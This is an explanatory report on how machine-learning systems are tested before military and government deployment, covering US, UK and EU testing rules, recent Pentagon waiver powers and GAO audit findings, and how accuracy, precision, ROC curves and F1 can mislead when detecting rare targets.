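# What should be tested in machine-learning systems before military or government deployment

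## What is tested when a machine-learning system is tested?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out a procedure from examples instead of a programmer writing the rules. Armies use it to find objects in aerial images and sort intelligence reports, and civilian agencies use it to match faces and flag claims for inspection. The buyer normally tests such software before putting it into service, and someone must decide before the test which properties to measure and what results are good enough.

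Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a general-purpose language model, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) wants its forces to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that its capacity to evaluate them has not kept up. Because language models raise problems of their own, the basic ideas are easier to see in a narrower model, such as one that finds missile launchers in aerial photographs.

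### Rules and examples

A programmer could try to write such a program by hand. Look for a long cylinder on a wheeled chassis, of roughly this length, casting roughly this shadow. For a tester, a program of that sort is "just software", in the phrase of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which the department wrote for its own test teams. The ordinary methods of software testing apply to it. (DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which the department's acquisition university keeps, lists no later edition of the guidebook.)

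With machine learning, the developers instead collect thousands of photographs and mark the launchers in them. They also choose an objective function, a formula that scores how well the program's answers match the marks. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the score stops improving. The result is the model, the trained component that turns inputs (photographs) into outputs (boxes around suspected launchers). An image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and most have no plain meaning, such as "length of chassis", that a person could identify.

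Testers should examine the objective function, because this formula alone defines a good answer during training. Suppose it penalizes a missed launcher and a false alarm equally, but the air force would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss. Training will then optimize the model for the wrong trade-off, and a test that scores the model with the same formula will not reveal the mistake.

### Model, system and human-machine team

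To find anything in the field, a model needs a camera, an aircraft, a radio link, a computer and a screen, and the system is the model together with all of these. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a small example in which a drone films the ground and a detection model draws boxes around people and vehicles. A separate program follows each box from frame to frame, and another projects the positions onto a map, using known markers as reference points. Even with a flawless detector, the system could therefore put a vehicle in the wrong place on the map. Most of the detector's mistakes were near the edges of the picture, but a drone pilot can partly make up for that weakness by keeping the target in the middle of the frame.

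When a test includes the people who operate the system and act on its output, it tests a human-machine team. An analyst who has watched the launcher finder get forty pictures right may accept the forty-first, in which the box surrounds a fuel truck. The model's error rate has not changed, but the team has made a mistake that a warier analyst would have caught. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds that fielding a system changes who decides what and who knows what. Those changes can affect the team's performance even when the technology stays the same.

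So a good score for the model does not establish that the system will perform well, still less that the team will. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the American forces should conduct operational tests of such systems, makes testing the bare model optional but requires testing of the integrated system. One reason is that engineers often have to compress or convert a model before it will run on an aircraft's computer, and the altered version may behave differently from the one that did well in the laboratory.

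### Training, validation, test and independent test sets

A model can do well on the photographs it was trained on by learning incidental details, such as a scratch on one lens or a cloud over one launcher. Statisticians call this overfitting. To detect it, developers have to set some of the photographs aside for testing before training begins.

Suppose the air force has 20,000 labelled photographs and holds back 4,000 for testing. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, common practice is to hold back between 10 and 30 per cent. The other 16,000 are for training and validation. The algorithm learns from the training set. The developers use the validation set, which consists of different photographs from the same population, to check progress and adjust the settings of the learning process. In k-fold cross-validation, each photograph is used for both purposes in turn. The developers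 might split the 16,000 into five parts of 3,200, train on four of them (12,800 photographs), check the result on the fifth, and repeat until they have used every part once as the check. They then train the chosen model on all 16,000.

The test set is used only after the model has finished learning. Under the Department of Defense manual, developers and testers share this set so that they evaluate the model in the same way. But developers who know the test photographs can keep adjusting the model, perhaps unintentionally, until it does well on them without getting better at finding launchers in other photographs. The manual therefore also provides for an independent test set, which must not share any photographs with the training, validation or test sets. Testers may not show it to the developers.

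The guidebook treats the independent photographs mainly as a further slice of the held-back data, with synthetic images added if needed. The manual calls for data that represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for faulty inputs. This stricter standard is more useful. If the air force took all 20,000 photographs over desert in summer, a slice of them can show only how well the model works over desert in summer. Testers need new pictures, such as launchers in snow, under netting or through a smeared lens, to learn how it works in the rest of the operational domain, meaning the range of places, conditions and tasks for which the air force intends the system.

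### From a measurement to a decision

A test on these photographs needs a target, a metric and a pass mark. A test target is the property that the test is meant to measure, such as the ability to find launchers at night or the time an analyst takes to notice a false alarm. A metric is the number used to measure that property. For finding launchers at night, it might be recall, the share of real launchers that the system finds, and for the analyst it might be the median delay in seconds. The pass mark is the value that the system must reach, say 90 per cent recall. In the US air force, these belong in a master plan for testing, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes as containing thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. The office that manages the programme draws up the plan, so the people responsible for delivering a system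 also have a large say in what it must achieve.

Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Suppose testers run the launcher finder on night photographs containing 1,000 launchers and it finds 870. Testing produces that data. Evaluation judges the data against the criteria, and the system fails because 87 per cent is below the required 90. The decision to field it normally belongs to an authority outside the test organisation, who also has to weigh need, cost and time. If a war has just begun and analysts currently take a week to find 700 of the 1,000 launchers, an official could reasonably field the system even though it failed. An official could also turn down a system that passed if it cost too much or would arrive two years late.

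Keeping these steps apart is worthwhile even when everyone is in a hurry, because urgency tends to lower the pass mark. Someone who needs a system to pass with a score of 87 might lower the mark to 85. Anyone who later opens the file will see that the system met its requirement and won't know that somebody accepted a risk by changing it.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while a system is being designed and built, to find faults and measure performance. Both contractors and the government do it, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The government does operational testing itself. Federal law (as published by GovInfo) defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users, and the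 evaluation of the results. For the launcher finder, developmental testing might mean engineers running stored photographs through the model and varying the altitude. Operational testing would mean having ordinary squadron analysts, tired and working over a patchy radio link, look for launchers that an opposing crew is trying to hide.

Realistic trials find many problems. In fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists four as effective, four as partly effective and three as not effective. Reasons for the lower ratings included poor reliability, failure to complete a primary mission, and poor performance against intended threats in some relevant conditions. The sample is small and includes weapon systems of all kinds, so it cannot show how well machine learning in particular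 performs.

Aircraft have traditionally gone through developmental testing first and operational testing second. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that passes both stages goes to the front line. The National Academies judge that this sequence served the air force well for about 70 years but does not work for AI. A model in service will certainly meet conditions that were not in its training data, and it then has to be retrained and evaluated again, so testing never ends. DOT&E wants to reduce or remove the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, mainly for speed. Sharing data between them makes sense. Letting the same people do all of the testing would be harder to defend, because an engineer who has worked on the launcher finder for a year knows which pictures it gets wrong and will avoid them out of habit.

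### Why methods for ordinary software and hardware fall short

Testers measure an aircraft's behaviour at a spread of speeds and heights, then calculate how it behaves in between. This works because the behaviour mostly changes smoothly from one condition to the next, and because engineers know from physics where it will not, for instance near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook gives five reasons why comprehensive testing of this kind is no longer feasible for many machine-learning components.

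The outputs of a machine-learning system are unpredictable in practice. Errors do not follow a known statistical pattern, and testers have no theory for predicting where the launcher finder's performance will change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound. Chance also affects how the model is trained. Seif and colleagues list some of the sources, including the random starting values of the parameters, the order in which examples arrive, and differences between versions of the software libraries. Two training runs on identical photographs can therefore produce different models.

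Models can also be very sensitive to small changes in their input. The launcher finder may box a launcher in one frame and miss it in the next because a thin cloud has dimmed the scene too slightly for an analyst to notice. Such a failure is hard to reproduce, because testers may be unable to recreate the exact input that caused it.

Machine-learning models are also opaque. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can trace the fault to a line of code, and testers can count how many lines their tests have run. Both methods help little with a model, because its behaviour lies in its parameters rather than in handwritten code. According to the guidebook, even developers often have a poor understanding of how their models work internally.

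The fourth difficulty, high dimensionality, comes partly from those hundreds of millions of parameters and partly from the number of ways that conditions can combine. If ten conditions might affect the launcher finder (altitude, sun angle, season, terrain, camouflage and so on) and each has just five settings, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testers would need nearly ten million photographs to cover each combination once, and they still wouldn't know what happens between the settings.

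Last, a model's behaviour depends on its training data in ways that are hard to trace. If most launchers in the training photographs stood on roads, the model may have learned to treat roads as a sign of launchers. A tester with access to the training set might suspect this, but testers often lack that access. Seif and colleagues note that developers' data are commonly proprietary, while the military's most relevant pictures may be too sensitive to give to a developer. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires programme managers to get the training data for the testers.

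Sensitivity is probably the most serious of these difficulties. Engineers could accept an opaque model if its behaviour between two tested conditions reliably stayed close to the results on either side. Without that assurance, estimating performance between tested conditions makes a model look more predictable than it is and hides its worst failures, as the guidebook acknowledges in its account of conventional test design. The department therefore tells testers to measure average performance across a planned range of conditions, and to measure worst-case performance separately by searching for inputs that make the model fail. Retraining complicates both measurements, because a launcher-finding model that learns from new photographs every month is strictly speaking a new model every month, and last spring's results describe a version no longer in use.

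A test programme that cannot cover everything has to choose what to test. Richard and colleagues sort the candidates under eight headings, including safety, security, human-machine teaming and robustness, which is how well performance holds when inputs change, degrade or come from an adversary. The choice can decide which system passes, even when every measurement is accurate. For example, one model might find 95 per cent of launchers by day and 60 per cent by night, while a rival finds 85 per cent by day and 80 per cent by night. Only the first would meet a requirement of 90 per cent by day, and only the rival would meet a requirement of 75 per cent by night. Buyers therefore face two questions about any test, which are what properties it should include and how far that choice settles the result before the first flight.

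## Which tests do governments require, and when can they be waived?

American, British and European authorities have published lists of what to test in a machine-learning system. Much of the content overlaps, but the authorities differ more on who can waive the tests. In the United States, the rules on who can do so have changed quickly since January 2026.

### What the official lists cover

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, has the longest list of requirements. Test plans must include metrics such as accuracy, recall and precision (the share of a system's positive outputs that are correct). Testers must also examine safety, security, whether people can interpret the model's decisions, and the department's five ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Eight more criteria concern the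 people who use the system. The manual deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples, like the launcher finder, and it excludes generative AI.

Two other American schemes sort tests by what is being tested. The Department of Defense's guidebook has four steps, covering the data, the model, the system and performance in the field. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads its adoption of AI, has four categories: the model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. Unlike the guidebook, the CDAO has a separate category for users but none for data.

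Richard and colleagues sorted 240 documented testing practices under eight headings, so their list is a useful check on the official ones, although they are not a government body. Two of the headings have few official counterparts. "Non-functional performance" covers delay, running cost and the ability to work with other equipment under load. "Behavioural stability" means that the system acts consistently from one run to the next and after updates.

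Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its January 2023 edition requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests must also show that the weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or requests operator input. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook of November 2024, covers military AI in general and turns the ministry's five ethical principles into duties for project teams. The reliability principle, for instance, requires a system to perform within accepted limits and the ministry to keep reviewing those limits as the system learns or moves to a new setting.

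American civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A model that decides which benefit claims to stop probably counts, but one that sorts the agency's mail does not. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it. If a vendor will not let them inspect a model, they must still test it, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers.

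In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a face-matching model used by border police, but not one that an army buys solely for military intelligence. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses in public administration and policing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under the 2024 text, systems that public authorities already had before the start date must comply by August 2030.

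A dash in the table means that a scheme has no separate heading or rule for the property.

| Property | Manual 5000.101 | Guidebook and CDAO | Richard and colleagues | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | JSP 936 | M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | Accuracy, precision, recall | Model | Functional performance | Works as intended in realistic trials | Performance within accepted limits | Testing before use | Article 15; metric declared to users |
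| Fit of the data | Representative test sets | Data (guidebook only) | – | Auditable data sources | Data quality | Quality and suitability of data | Article 10 |
| Changed conditions | Robustness | – | Robustness | Realistic environments | Review in new settings | Monitoring for changes in context | Article 15 |
| Attack | Counter-AI techniques | – | Security | Adaptive opponents | Security | Security, through monitoring | Article 15 |
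| Errors across groups | "Equitable" principle; bias | – | Differential performance | Unintended bias | Bias and harm | Effects on civil rights | Article 10 (bias in data) |
| People and system together | Eight criteria | Human-systems integration (CDAO only) | Human-machine teaming | Human judgement over force | Human-centred use | Training and oversight | Article 14 (oversight) |
| Safety | System safety | – | Safety | Few unintended attacks | Safety | Fail-safes | Article 9 |
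| Performance after fielding | Drift and updates | Fielded performance (guidebook only) | Monitoring stage | New tests after changes | Regular review | Ongoing monitoring | Article 72 |
| Consistency | Variation between training runs | – | Behavioural stability | – | Part of reliability | – | Article 15 |

The schemes all call for checks on whether the system does its job, how people will use or oversee it, and how it performs once in service. None sets a pass mark. Each programme sets its own required values under the manual, and Article 9 of the EU Act lets the provider choose its own metrics and thresholds, provided it does so before testing. A system that detects launchers with 60 per cent recall could satisfy any of the military lists if its buyer had set 60 per cent as the requirement.

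The civilian rules are weakest on testing users. Both M-25-21 and the EU Act require trained people to oversee the system, but neither requires a trial of how often those people catch its mistakes. An agency could probably technically comply with either by using a trained reviewer who approves nearly every recommendation. The military lists are vaguer than the civilian rules about errors across groups. The manual covers the subject only through the word "equitable" and a mention of bias, while Richard and colleagues give it a heading but have no heading for data.

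### Who can waive the tests

The guidebook is advice, so nobody needs permission to depart from it. The Department of Defense's manual is binding within the department, but the director of the operational test office (DOT&E) can approve exceptions for programmes on the department's test oversight list. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

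Civilian agencies can also waive requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of M-25-21's minimum practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must track these waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary. In the EU, a national regulator can allow a high-risk system into service before its formal assessment if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security. In an emergency, police can start using such a system and apply for permission afterwards.

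Each of these exceptions covers a particular system, and an identifiable official has to answer for it. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, created a much broader power. Under his AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), a "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with security authorizations, contracting and hiring rules. Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

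The board cannot waive tests required by statute. For example, federal law bars a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. But most of what manual 5000.101 adds for machine learning, such as the independent test set, the criteria for users and the checks for drift (loss of performance as the world changes), appears to rest on department policy, so the board could waive it. A language model that the department licenses from a company is unlikely to count as a major weapons programme, and the manual does not cover it.

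Hegseth also put the board under the Under Secretary for research and engineering, whose office publishes the guidebook and approves the developmental test strategies of some of the largest programmes. The same Under Secretary has supervised CDAO since August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit. Hegseth now expects CDAO to report each month on how fast it deploys AI. This arrangement is awkward because one official is responsible for the speed of adoption, for much of the testing, and for the power to waive tests. The director of operational testing does not report to that official, but Hegseth did not say in the strategy whether the board can overrule the director's refusal of an exception.

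### The 30-day rule and Memorandum 11

The Department of War's strategy also directs CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying models. If a vendor releases a new version every six weeks, testers will have about nine versions a year to test from that vendor alone. They will have less than 30 days for each, because security checks and integration must fit into the same period.

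Hegseth set no minimum test for those 30 days. The strategy requires measurement of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. Under it, future funding should depend mainly on usage and mission effect. It requires benchmarks for only one property of a model, "objectivity". Funding by usage is risky because heavy use doesn't show that a model is accurate. Analysts may use a launcher finder constantly because it is fast and their commander expects it, for months before anyone checks how many fuel trucks it has marked as launchers.

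The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets further testing requirements. It applies to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. All AI that these bodies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must test it to assure its confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability.

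Some of the definitions are demanding. Robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions", so a system built to find launchers in deserts would have to retain some ability to find them in snow. Controllability means that people can monitor how a system operates and what it produces, and correct it when needed. But neither of the memorandum's lists mentions safety, errors across groups or how well people perform with the system, all of which the 2024 manual covers in some form.

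The memorandum gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the revision soon and thought it might radically change the American approach. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for a smaller change, an update to definitions that nobody can agree on. The wording matters for testing because a weapon that falls outside the definition does not have to undergo the directive's special reviews.

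The defence and intelligence chiefs had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials. The officials would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay classified. Another policy, due in 90 days, was to bring the rules for AI in national security systems as close to M-25-21 as appropriate. If that policy followed M-25-21 closely, military and intelligence users would have to test high-impact AI as civilian agencies do, and the same waivers would be available to them.

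Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. On testing, the memorandum is better than either description suggests. It orders common testing methods, calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money, and asks agencies to fund research on reliability and control. But it gives the same officials the same 120 days to speed up purchasing of the newest models and to work out how to test them.

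### What auditors found

Hegseth had already weakened the office best placed to resist a waiver. In May 2025 he ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the armed services. Lower-ranking staff without supervisory authority took on the deputies' duties on top of their own. The director told GAO, which later examined the reorganization, that he was trying to upgrade the posts.

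Rank matters because testers often have to bring a programme's managers bad news. A deputy with a general's standing can insist on a night trial that the managers would rather skip, while a junior official may have trouble getting a meeting with them. However, GAO did not show harm to any particular test, and it made no formal recommendations. Congress asked DOT&E to report, within 60 days of a 2026 spending law taking effect, on how the reorganization had affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. DOT&E's public reports, which supplied the effectiveness ratings for fiscal year 2025, ended in August 2026.

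GAO's October 2026 audit examines the department's rules for "Responsible AI", which began with five ethical principles in 2020. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks for different parts of the department. By February 2026, the department had counted 378 uses of AI. According to GAO, CDAO writes the guidance and the services and agencies carry it out, so whether a rule affects a particular system depends largely on the people running that system.

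To see what they had done, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. The uses included weapons for target recognition and for defeating camouflage, as Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the results:

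- Four of the ten respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Four said that their offices had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said that someone would.
- All ten had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

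The first result matters most for testing, because testers measure a system against its requirements, and a system cannot fail on a property the requirements omit. The governance result is less reassuring than it looks, because an oversight body can exist for years without asking for any measurements.

GAO acknowledged that ten uses out of at least 378 cannot show how common these problems are. The survey ended five months before Hegseth issued his strategy, so it shows that compliance was patchy before the waiver board existed, but not what the board has done.

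Central support was also limited. The Responsible AI Division in CDAO, whose job includes building trust through testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). EconoTimes adds that CDAO officials did not expect to fill the rest while restructuring the division. A council that was supposed to settle shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage. The department accepted both recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open in October.

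In a separate GAO audit of AI purchasing, officials at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, said their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned. If one agency discovers that its contract gave it no right to test a vendor's model properly, another may therefore sign a contract with the same flaw.

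### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues in the Department of War's strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He sees military AI as a race in which models improve so quickly that a force that waits a year will fight with an obsolete one. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who runs the waiver board, argues in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that speed "defines victory". Trump adds in his memorandum that AI can protect soldiers and make operations more precise, with less harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular system, delaying it for testing leads to deaths it would have prevented.

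A made-up example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose analysts working by hand cause ten wrongful strikes a year, and a new model has an 80 per cent chance of reducing that to four and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 25. Suppose also that either a three-month test or three months of closely watched use will reveal whether the model is better or worse, and that commanders will then drop a bad model and return to analysis by hand.

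- If they test first, they can expect 2.5 wrongful strikes during the test and 3.9 over the remaining nine months, or 6.4 in the first year.
- If they field the model at once and watch it closely, they can expect 2.05 in the first three months and the same 3.9 afterwards, or 5.95.
- If they field it at once and nobody notices a bad model all year, they can expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 25 = 8.2.

On these numbers, Hegseth is right only if someone is closely monitoring the model and the chance that it is an improvement is at least about 71 per cent. Without monitoring, testing first is clearly better. An official who wants to skip the test should therefore be able to say why the model is probably better than what it replaces and who will notice if it is not. Three of GAO's ten respondents could not have said with confidence who would notice.

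Hegseth also believes that people learn things from using AI that they cannot learn from tests. He wants AI in operators' hands, feedback within days and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He has a point, because no test team will think of everything that a tired analyst or an inventive enemy will do. Richard and colleagues agree that some evidence about agents, meaning systems that plan steps and use tools to pursue a goal, can come only from service. But they want commanders to field such systems in stages, set conditions under which old test results expire, and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Hegseth plans to put the latest model in front of three million people through a platform called GenAI.mil. That would produce plenty of feedback, but any mistake the model makes would spread across the whole department before the feedback arrives.

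People who want testing first usually say they are not asking for delay. The Department of Defense argued in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI would speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. GAO also argues that responsible development lets troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently". In its guidebook, the department recommends involving testers early to avoid costly rework later. Soldiers also learn to trust a tool by using it, but a run of easy successes can teach them to trust it too much. Testing the tool on hard pictures can reveal that excess trust before it leads to a mistaken strike on, for example, a fuel truck.

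Hegseth's 30-day deadline makes no distinction between a model that helps to choose targets and one that drafts leave requests. The best argument for it is that most uses of AI are more like drafting leave requests. A model that does this can go into service right away, without months of operational testing, because its users will spot most errors and the rest will do little damage. That is a reason to sort uses by the harm they can do, as the budget office did for civilian agencies when it reserved its strictest rules for high-impact AI.

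## What does an accuracy figure show?

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of them, accuracy was the most common metric for models that give yes-or-no answers. Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model detects something as rare as a missile launcher.

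### The four outcomes

Suppose the air force tests its launcher finder on 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The system either marks a vehicle as a launcher or leaves it unmarked, and either decision can be right or wrong.

| | Marked as a launcher | Left unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives (misses) |
| Other vehicle | 198 false positives (false alarms) | 9,702 true negatives |

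The usual metrics all come from these four counts:

- Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all vehicles = 9,792 / 10,000 = 97.9 per cent
- Recall = true positives / all launchers = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent
- False-positive rate = false positives / all other vehicles = 198 / 9,900 = 2 per cent
- Precision = true positives / all marked vehicles = 90 / 288 = 31 per cent

So more than two thirds of the vehicles that the system marks are not launchers, although its accuracy is nearly 98 per cent. This is because the false-positive rate of 2 per cent applies to 9,900 vehicles, while the recall of 90 per cent applies to only 100.

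A model that always answers "not a launcher" would be right about the 9,900 other vehicles but miss all 100 launchers. Its accuracy would be 99.0 per cent, higher than the real system's. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more extreme case, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would be 99.99999 per cent accurate.

Accuracy has this flaw because it counts every error equally. Flores and colleagues show that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by total harm if a miss does exactly as much harm as a false alarm. On that assumption, the useless model is better, because it makes 100 errors and the launcher finder makes 208.

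An accuracy figure can therefore support a claim about the overall number of errors, if the test has the same mix of cases as the real work. That may be all a buyer needs when both kinds of error do similar damage, as when a model sorts letters between two departments of similar size. But the figure doesn't show which errors the system makes. A system that found no launchers and raised 108 false alarms would also score 97.9 per cent.

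Military testers often use other names for these metrics. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition by radar, lists the main ones as probability of detection, which is recall, and probability of false alarm, which is the false-positive rate. A detector that searches whole images needs a different measure of false alarms, because there is no fixed number of places where a launcher could be but isn't, and so no total of true negatives. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes two substitutes, the number of false detections per frame and the share of the image area they cover. The count per frame is more useful for planning analysts' shifts. At half a false alarm per frame, 2,000 frames would give analysts 1,000 false alarms to check.

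### How precision depends on the share of launchers

Recall is calculated only from launchers and the false-positive rate only from other vehicles, so neither changes merely because launchers become rarer. Precision depends on both kinds of vehicle, so it falls. If *p* is the share of launchers, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With recall still at 90 per cent and the false-positive rate at 2 per cent, the launcher finder would score as follows.

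| Launchers per 10,000 vehicles | Launchers found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83.3% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31.3% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4.3% | 98.0% |

As launchers become rarer, precision falls sharply while accuracy rises slightly. A vendor who tests on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles could truthfully report 98 per cent precision for a system whose alarms will nearly all be false in service. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten alarms to be real.

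A requirement for "90 per cent precision" therefore means little unless it also states the base rate, the share of vehicles that are launchers. Testers who know recall and the false-positive rate can calculate precision for any base rate they expect. This assumes that launchers and other vehicles look the same in both places, and Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that real data rarely fit such assumptions.

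### Where to set the threshold

Most models of this kind give each vehicle a score, and the system marks every vehicle that scores above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the system finds more launchers but also raises more false alarms. The launcher finder might offer these three settings, with the middle one used in the test above.

| Threshold | Launchers found | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
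|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 0.3% | 70% |
| Middle | 90 | 198 | 2% | 31% |
| Low | 97 | 792 | 8% | 11% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, while a good model's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen launcher gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other vehicle, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

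The ROC curve can make a system that looks for rare objects seem better than it is. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one shifts the launcher finder less than 2 per cent of the way along the horizontal axis, but it adds 168 false alarms. For this reason, *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026), which tests ways of finding mines from drones, also reports average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. When Baygin and colleagues took a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives and repeated each negative 99 times, the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

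An analyst in the field works with one threshold at a time, so a buyer needs results for the threshold that the system will use. Even at that threshold, the number of false alarms may vary between locations. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a test on pictures from mountain searches, with thresholds set at one location to give 0.5 or 1.0 false alarms per frame. At 15 other locations, no detector working alone kept to its target. When a second model on the ground checked the detections, the rate stayed within 1.6 times the target.

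### F1 and the cost of errors

Many evaluations combine precision and recall into a single number called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system cannot get a good F1 by marking everything. At the middle threshold, the launcher finder has an F1 of 0.46, but so would a system that found only 31 launchers and raised three false alarms. The first gives analysts a lot of fuel trucks to look at, and the second misses 69 launchers. According to the guidebook, decision makers in most real missions are not indifferent between models with the same F1. A more general version, F-beta, lets testers give recall more weight than precision, but they still have to decide how much more.

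Giving each error a penalty is clearer. If the air force would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss, as before, a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10. The total penalty is then 30 × 10 + 30 = 330 at the high threshold, 10 × 10 + 198 = 298 at the middle one, and 3 × 10 + 792 = 822 at the low one, so the middle threshold is best. Choosing by F1 would have led to the high threshold, where F1 is 0.70. Baygin and colleagues found the same conflict in simulated data, with the penalty for a miss set at 20 times that for a false alarm. Of five rules for choosing a threshold, the one that maximized F1 led to the highest total penalty, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, compared with 274.0 for the rule with the lowest.

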